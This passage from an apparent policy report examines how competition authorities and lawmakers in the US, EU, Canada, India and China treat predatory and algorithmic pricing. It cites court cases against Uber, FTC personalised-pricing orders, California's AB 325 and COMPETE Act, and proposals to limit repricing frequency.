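The Third Circuit accepted that companies do not break the law merely by using the same software. A group supporting the hotels had asked whether petrol stations would break it by using the same pricing formulas in Excel. The judges replied that the hotel guests alleged much more, including that confidential data from each hotel fed into recommendations for the others.

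### The predation cases against Uber

Uber sets its fares by algorithm, and competitors have accused it of predatory pricing. Sidecar, a ride-hailing company that closed at the end of 2015, sued Uber in California in 2018, claiming that Uber had subsidised both passengers and drivers to force Sidecar out of the market. In January 2020 a federal judge dismissed the complaint because it did not plausibly show that Uber alone had market power while Lyft was still competing. In May he allowed an amended complaint to proceed.

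Desoto Cab, a San Francisco taxi company, had made a similar claim in 2016. Neither case led to a finding that Uber's fares were predatory.

In India, the taxi company Meru complained that Uber was selling rides at a loss in and around Delhi. India's competition authority refused to investigate, but an appeal tribunal ordered it to, and the Supreme Court upheld that order in 2019. The court noted an alleged loss of 204 rupees per trip, which it thought made little economic sense unless Uber wanted to eliminate competition. The authority closed the case in 2021 after finding that Uber was not dominant in the area, where it competed with the Indian company Ola.

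The algorithm did not affect the outcome of any of these cases. Uber's software calculated individual fares, but the alleged losses came from subsidies its managers chose to offer. The main dispute was whether Uber had enough market power, which would also have arisen if Uber had used a fixed fare list. No court had to decide whether to average Uber's prices over all its rides or look only at the rides a competitor might have won.

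### Strategies that software learned

The Third Circuit came closest to considering a learned strategy when it discussed timing. The Atlantic City hotels argued that a conspiracy was implausible because they had adopted the software over a span of 14 years. The judges answered that such software adapts to new data, so collusion could begin long after a hotel starts using it. The guests still have to prove that the hotels agreed with each other, and the court drew no conclusion about how the software works.

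Suppose instead that two hotels shared no confidential data and used separate programs, each of which learned not to undercut the other. A section 1 claim would probably fail, because the Ninth Circuit restated the rule that competitors may knowingly follow each other's prices if they do so independently.

A predation claim against a seller that uses a learning algorithm would not require proof of an agreement, because section 2 of the Sherman Act and Article 102 apply to a firm acting alone. But the accuser would need the firm's costs and pricing records, which outsiders rarely have. American plaintiffs normally get access to such records only if their complaint survives a motion to dismiss. The Third Circuit declined to require technical details at that stage in a price-fixing case, which could help predation plaintiffs as well. The pending Amazon cases may produce a ruling on pricing software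 sooner, but they are mainly about high prices.

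## What have competition authorities and legislators said and done?

Most official action on pricing software concerns high prices, especially when competitors use the same program. American agencies have given little attention to software that drives out a rival with low prices, but British and OECD papers have discussed it. India and China have detailed rules on selling below cost, and China's newest ones cover software that cuts a merchant's price automatically.

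### The FTC and personalised prices

On 28 October 2026 the FTC (2026) ordered nine companies to explain how they set prices: Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart. It wants to know whether people pay different prices for the same thing because of their personal data or loyalty scheme membership, and whether ride and delivery companies use workers' data to set their pay. The companies have 45 days to reply (James, 2026), so the first answers are due in mid-December. The orders are part of a market study and do not allege that anyone broke the law.

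Delta and JetBlue deny using personal data to set individual fares, according to ABC News' *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal* (2026). Delta added that it has "zero tolerance for discriminatory or predatory pricing", but by "predatory" it seems to have meant taking advantage of customers. The questions the FTC has described also concern customers, and ask how prices differ from one person to another. A study of predation would also need the cost of serving each person.

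The FTC had already proposed a policy in August. It has no power from Congress to ban personalised pricing, but it can act against unfair or deceptive practices. The *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) would require a business to disclose a personalised price wherever customers expect everyone to pay the same, along with the basis for the price and the types of data behind it. Telling customers that a price was "specially selected" for them would not be enough. The policy would not be binding, and the public had until 21 November to comment on it.

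All seven of the FTC's examples involve someone paying more. In one, a ride company charges a higher fare to a user whose phone has no competing app. The company could use the same data for targeted predation. Suppose a ride costs the company 10, and it charges 14 to users without a competing app and 8 to users with one. The FTC's example covers the fare of 14, but a competitor would complain about the fare of 8, which is below cost even if the average fare is not.

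The disclosure duty would apply to both fares. A user who learned that the discount depended on the apps on their phone could tell the competitor, giving it a first piece of evidence. But the user has no reason to complain about a cheap ride, and the notice would not reveal the company's costs.

Personalised pricing can also harm buyers when only one firm has the data for it, as is often the case when an established firm competes with a newcomer. The FTC cites research by Andrew Rhodes and Jidong Zhou, who found that consumers can be worse off when only some companies in a market personalise prices than when all or none do.

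### The Justice Department and agreements

The US Department of Justice treats pricing software mainly as a possible means of price-fixing. Daniel Glad, who leads the department's criminal antitrust enforcement, considered in his May 2026 speech *Old Crime, New Code* what would happen if two competitors took pricing advice from the same language model. He noted that most AI providers train their models on users' inputs by default, so one firm's confidential data could affect the prices recommended to the other. If both firms knew this, the model could become the hub of a conspiracy, though prosecutors would still have to prove that the firms had agreed.

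Glad said that intent lies in the human decision to contribute to a system and rely on it. Under this approach, a predation case would depend mainly on what managers knew when they kept using the software, and nobody would have to find a plan inside the program. But Glad was speaking only about agreements between competitors, and no American court has adopted this approach for a single firm's low prices.

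The department's methods of detection also suit cartels better than predators acting alone. The first cartel member to confess can escape prosecution, and in January 2026 the department paid a whistleblower $1 million for information about bid-rigging. A lone predator has no accomplice who might confess first. Its software does leave evidence, though, since Glad pointed out that every query to a pricing assistant is logged and every change of settings is timestamped.

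In September Glad told companies to find out what data go into their pricing tools and where the results go, and to involve antitrust staff when introducing the tools. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) describes this as a compliance message. The message creates no duty to test what prices the software learns.

The two federal agencies also asked for comments in early 2026 on new guidance about cooperation between competitors. They named algorithmic pricing as one possible topic, according to LexBlog (2026). The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, wanted the guidance to require evidence of coordination, not just parallel use of the same software. State attorneys general wanted strong enforcement and acknowledged research suggesting that algorithms may learn tacit collusion. But *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*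 reports that they too treated an agreement as necessary for a violation. Neither proposal would make it unlawful for two independent programs to learn not to undercut each other.

### New state laws

Legislators in at least 30 US states considered bills about pricing in 2026. California and New York already have laws aimed at shared pricing software, and California has two other laws that matter for a seller acting alone.

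| Law | In force from | What it forbids | Does it reach a seller acting alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 325 | 1 January 2026 | Using or distributing a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing someone to adopt its recommended price | Only if it coerces another firm in this way |
| New York's rent-algorithm law | 15 December 2025 | Agreements between landlords not to compete, including through software that combines their data to recommend rents | No, if it uses only its own data |
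| California's COMPETE Act (AB 1776) | 1 January 2027 | Monopolisation and related conduct by one firm | Yes |
| California's Unfair Practices Act | Long in force | Selling below cost in order to injure competitors or destroy competition | Yes, even if it is not dominant |

AB 325 defines a common pricing algorithm as a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence a price. The data can be public, so the law covers more than the terms of RealPage's federal settlement do. But the definition doesn't cover a program that one firm writes and uses by itself, even if the program tracks every competitor.

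AB 325's ban on coercion does not cover coercive pricing as Brown and MacKay describe it, because their fast seller uses its own software and never asks its rival to adopt a recommended price. The ban would more naturally apply to a software company that threatened to cut off a landlord who rejected its recommendations.

AB 325 also makes it easier to bring complaints under California's antitrust statute, as Mondaq's *California State Assembly Passes Bill Expanding the Cartwright Act* notes. Plaintiffs must still plausibly allege an agreement, but they need not allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. This helps customers who see several firms raise prices together but cannot yet inspect the software.

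New York's law covers landlords and the companies that supply rent-setting software, and applies to those who act knowingly or recklessly. Like AB 325, it does not exempt public data. RealPage sued in November 2025 to have the New York law struck down as a restriction on speech. Neither state's law addresses low prices.

### Does an American plaintiff have to prove recoupment?

California's main antitrust statute, the Cartwright Act of 1907, long covered agreements but not monopolisation by one firm. In 2022 the legislature asked for a study of whether to change this, which led to the recommendation in the California Law Revision Commission's *Antitrust Law* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the COMPETE Act on 30 September 2026. It will let the state attorney general and district attorneys sue individual firms, according to CalMatters' *Newsom signs anti-monopoly bill after bruising legislative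 battle* (2026).

The bill originally went much further than federal law on predation. According to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1776* (2026), the April version would have treated a price below cost and a good prospect of recoupment as evidence, but would not have required a plaintiff to prove either. That rule could have applied to the low-cost seller in the Munich experiments, which excluded its rivals without ever pricing below its unit cost.

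In *Competing Against Competition*, Fruits, Albrecht and colleagues (2026) objected that the bill weakened the tests courts use to separate anticompetitive conduct from ordinary competition. The bill also made the as-efficient competitor test and minimum levels of market power optional. A firm planning a price cut cannot easily predict how a court will weigh optional factors. The objection is strongest for a seller whose software changes thousands of prices a day, because a lawyer could not review each change.

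Lawmakers amended the bill heavily in August, so descriptions from the spring may not match the final Act. One change removed customers' and competitors' right to sue under the new monopolisation provision, as Morgan Lewis' *California Senate Strips Private Right of Action* (2026) explains. A small shop driven out of the market by pricing software would therefore have to persuade a public prosecutor to take its case.

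Another amendment deleted a ban on weighing harm in one market against benefits in another. Economic Liberties' *COMPETE Act Passes California Legislature Stripped of Its Teeth* warns that monopolists could now defend abuse in one market by citing supposed benefits elsewhere. For example, a delivery company accused of using low prices to drive a rival out of the grocery market might argue that doing so lets it offer cheaper restaurant meals.

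California's older Unfair Practices Act already lets competitors sue over sales below cost without proving recoupment. A state appeals court confirmed this in 2010, in a case the *San Francisco Bay Guardian* won against a rival weekly that had sold advertising below cost. The Act includes overheads in cost, so the hypothetical firm discussed earlier, with an average variable cost of 6 and an average total cost of 9, could break this law by charging 7, a price that federal law would usually allow.

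The older Act requires a purpose of injuring competitors or destroying competition, but the law presumes that purpose if the plaintiff shows sales below cost and their injurious effect. The presumption could matter a great deal when software learned the price, because the plaintiff would not have to find a predatory plan in the training records, and the seller would have to offer an innocent explanation. The drawback is that a firm with badly designed software might struggle to give one, even if it gained nothing from its rival's exit.

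Proposals to change federal law have not passed. Amy Klobuchar and colleagues introduced a U.S. Senate bill in January 2025 to deter exclusionary conduct, and a 2021 version would have removed the need to prove that recoupment was likely. A newer House bill is about high prices. Mary Gay Scanlon's office says in *Congresswoman Scanlon Introduces Legislation to Help Americans Fight Back* that the bill would make it easier to sue companies for illegally raising prices, restricting wages or creating artificial shortages.

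### Europe, the OECD and Canada

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors compare a pricing algorithm to an employee or outside consultant working under the firm's control, so the firm is liable for an unlawful pricing practice even if an algorithm chose the price. The guidelines cover agreements between firms, but it would be odd to apply a different rule to a dominant firm's price cuts. The comparison doesn't settle whether a learned policy can count as a plan, which matters under the Commission's Article 102 guidelines when a price lies between the two cost benchmarks.

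Since May 2022, EU consumer law has required online sellers to tell buyers when they have used automated decision-making to personalise a price. The FTC's proposal would also require sellers to disclose what kinds of data they had used.

In a 2021 research paper on how algorithms can reduce competition and harm consumers, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority discussed the possibility that an established firm could exclude a newcomer by aiming price cuts at the customers most likely to switch. A 2023 background note by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, also covered predatory pricing in its survey of how algorithms might exclude competitors. Both documents describe a risk without creating new legal tests.

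In June 2025, Canada's Competition Bureau published a discussion paper on algorithmic pricing that covers abuse of dominance as well as collusion, and it later published a summary of the responses. Canadian law may be better suited than most to prices that nobody planned. Since December 2023, the Competition Tribunal has been able to prohibit conduct by a dominant firm that substantially lessens competition, even without finding an anticompetitive purpose. The firm has a defence if the effect comes from superior competitive performance. A financial penalty still requires proof of both purpose and effect, so a firm with no predatory plan might have to change its software but would not be fined.

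### India's rules on measuring cost

India forbids dominant firms from selling below cost to reduce competition or eliminate competitors. New regulations on how to measure cost took effect in May 2025. The Competition Commission of India normally uses average variable cost, but it may use average total cost, average avoidable cost or long-run average incremental cost where appropriate to the case. It decided against writing separate cost rules for digital markets.

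The choice of cost measure could determine the result for a delivery app. Suppose each delivery costs the company 40 rupees in riders' pay and 30 in software and other overheads, and the customer pays 50. The price is above average variable cost but below average total cost. Choosing the measure case by case lets the Commission take into account that an app's largest costs may be fixed, but the company cannot be sure in advance what minimum price to set in its software.

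In several Indian cases, proving dominance has been a bigger obstacle than proving that prices were below cost. When the mobile operator Jio entered the market with free calls and data, its competitor Bharti Airtel complained of predatory pricing. The Competition Commission of India rejected the complaint in 2017 because Jio was a newcomer and not dominant. It closed the case over Uber's fares in Delhi for a similar reason. A well-funded seller using a learning algorithm could therefore price below cost for years without breaking this rule, as long as it was not yet dominant.

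The Commission's study of AI and competition, published in October 2025, mainly covers collusion, discrimination between customers and access to data, but it also names predatory pricing as a concern. It recommends that firms voluntarily audit their own systems and includes a guide to doing so.

### China's rules on selling below cost

Chinese law restricts low prices in more ways than American or European law does. The Price Law, in force since 1998, forbids selling below cost to squeeze out competitors or monopolise a market. It calls this dumping, though the rule has nothing to do with exports. The rule applies even to sellers that are not dominant, but it allows them to clear fresh, seasonal or overstocked goods below cost. The Anti-Monopoly Law separately forbids dominant firms to sell below cost without a good reason. Since 2022 it has also explicitly forbidden firms to use data, algorithms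 or platform rules to commit the abuses it prohibits.

Online platforms have become the main concern. In 2025 Meituan, Alibaba and JD.com fought an expensive price war over meal delivery, and restaurants complained that they had to pay for part of the discounts. A revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in effect since 15 October 2025, forbids platforms from directly or indirectly forcing merchants to sell below cost under the platform's pricing rules in a way that disrupts competition. The maximum fine is 2 million yuan (about $280,000), which is tiny for companies of this size.

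Rules on internet platform pricing followed on 10 April 2026. Among other things, they prohibit platforms from forcing merchants to use software that automatically matches or cuts prices. Suppose a noodle shop charges 10 yuan for a bowl that costs it 8. If the platform's software lowers the price to 7 to match a competitor, the shop loses 1 yuan on every bowl, although its owner never chose that price. The rules hold the platform responsible for imposing the software, so an investigator does not have to attribute intent to the software.

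The rules are less useful against a platform or merchant whose own software learns to undercut rivals. An investigator would have to rely on the older laws and show that the aim was to squeeze out competitors. In July 2025 the government proposed amending the Price Law to cover services more clearly and to forbid using data and algorithms for unfair pricing.

China also aims to do more than protect buyers from a future monopoly. Officials have been campaigning against "involution", their term for competition so fierce that everyone loses money. Under this policy, a price war among several strong firms may count as a problem even if none of them could recoup its losses. Stopping such a price war would deprive buyers of low prices and give them little in return.

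### Limits on how often sellers reprice

Alexander MacKay and Samuel Weinstein argue in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* that antitrust law cannot remedy high prices that arise without collusion. They propose instead regulating when and how firms set prices, for example by limiting how often prices may change or by stopping a firm's software from relying on competitors' prices.

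In Brown and MacKay's numerical example, requiring both sellers to set their prices at the same time would bring prices most of the way back to the competitive level of 1. Even with full commitment, the fast seller would charge 1.14 instead of 1.93, and its rival would charge 1.05 instead of 2.15. Forbidding the fast seller's software to react to its rival would have the same effect.

A limit must apply to every seller, since slowing down only one petrol retailer in Melbourne raised margins.

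Making sellers change prices less often does little against those that punish each other for undercutting. In the duopoly used throughout, a seller that undercuts the monopoly price gains 2.50 an hour until the other responds, then loses 2.25 an hour while both charge the competitive price. If each can change its price only once a day, the undercutter gains 60 on the first day, but two days of competitive prices then cost it 108, so punishment still deters undercutting.

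Since 2001, petrol stations in Western Australia have had to announce the next day's price and keep it for 24 hours. David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos reported in 2019 that stations in Perth still learned to coordinate. Large retailers led price increases and experimented until the others followed, and margins grew. The rule also made everyone's prices public, which may have helped them coordinate.

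Some governments restrict only price increases. Austrian petrol stations may raise prices once a day, at noon, but cut them at any time, and in March 2026 CPI reported a new daily cap on fuel price increases in Germany. Such rules protect drivers from several increases in a day but still allow the immediate price cuts on which coercive pricing depends.

A ban on reacting to rivals could prevent useful competition, such as the price cuts Amazon merchants made when they first used repricing software. Software could also get around the ban by learning from its own sales, since a sudden loss of customers suggests that a competitor has become cheaper. Douglas and colleagues showed that identical programs can reach high prices without observing each other.

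Neither rule would do much to prevent predation, because a firm that plans to charge 7 until its rival closes can leave its price at 7 for months. The ban on reacting would make it harder to aim discounts at a newcomer's offers, but it would also stop an honest shop from automatically matching a competitor's sale.

### Testing before use, and rules for platforms

A duty to test pricing software would fall on the people who know its goal and the seller's costs. A firm could run the software against simulated rivals and check whether its low prices depend on those rivals leaving the market. But most small merchants buy a repricer and could not run this test, so the duty would have to fall partly on the vendor, who would know how the program learns, though only the merchant would know what each product costs. AB 325 offers a precedent because it covers both distributors and users of shared pricing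 algorithms.

Regulators would also have to specify the test, because firms could otherwise choose simulated rivals that never run out of money, which would make predation unprofitable. A standard set of simulated markets would prevent this, but developers might then train their software to behave well only in those markets.

Platforms are in a better position to watch for exclusion as it happens. A marketplace can see every seller's price, how quickly each one reprices, and who leaves. It could require software to make all its price changes at the same time, or warn a seller whose price falls below a minimum cost the seller has declared. But the platform may profit from giving one seller, or itself, a speed advantage. Rules like China's, which restrict what platforms can impose on merchants, address part of this conflict of interest, but they would not stop a platform from using every merchant's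 sales data to decide which of them to undercut.
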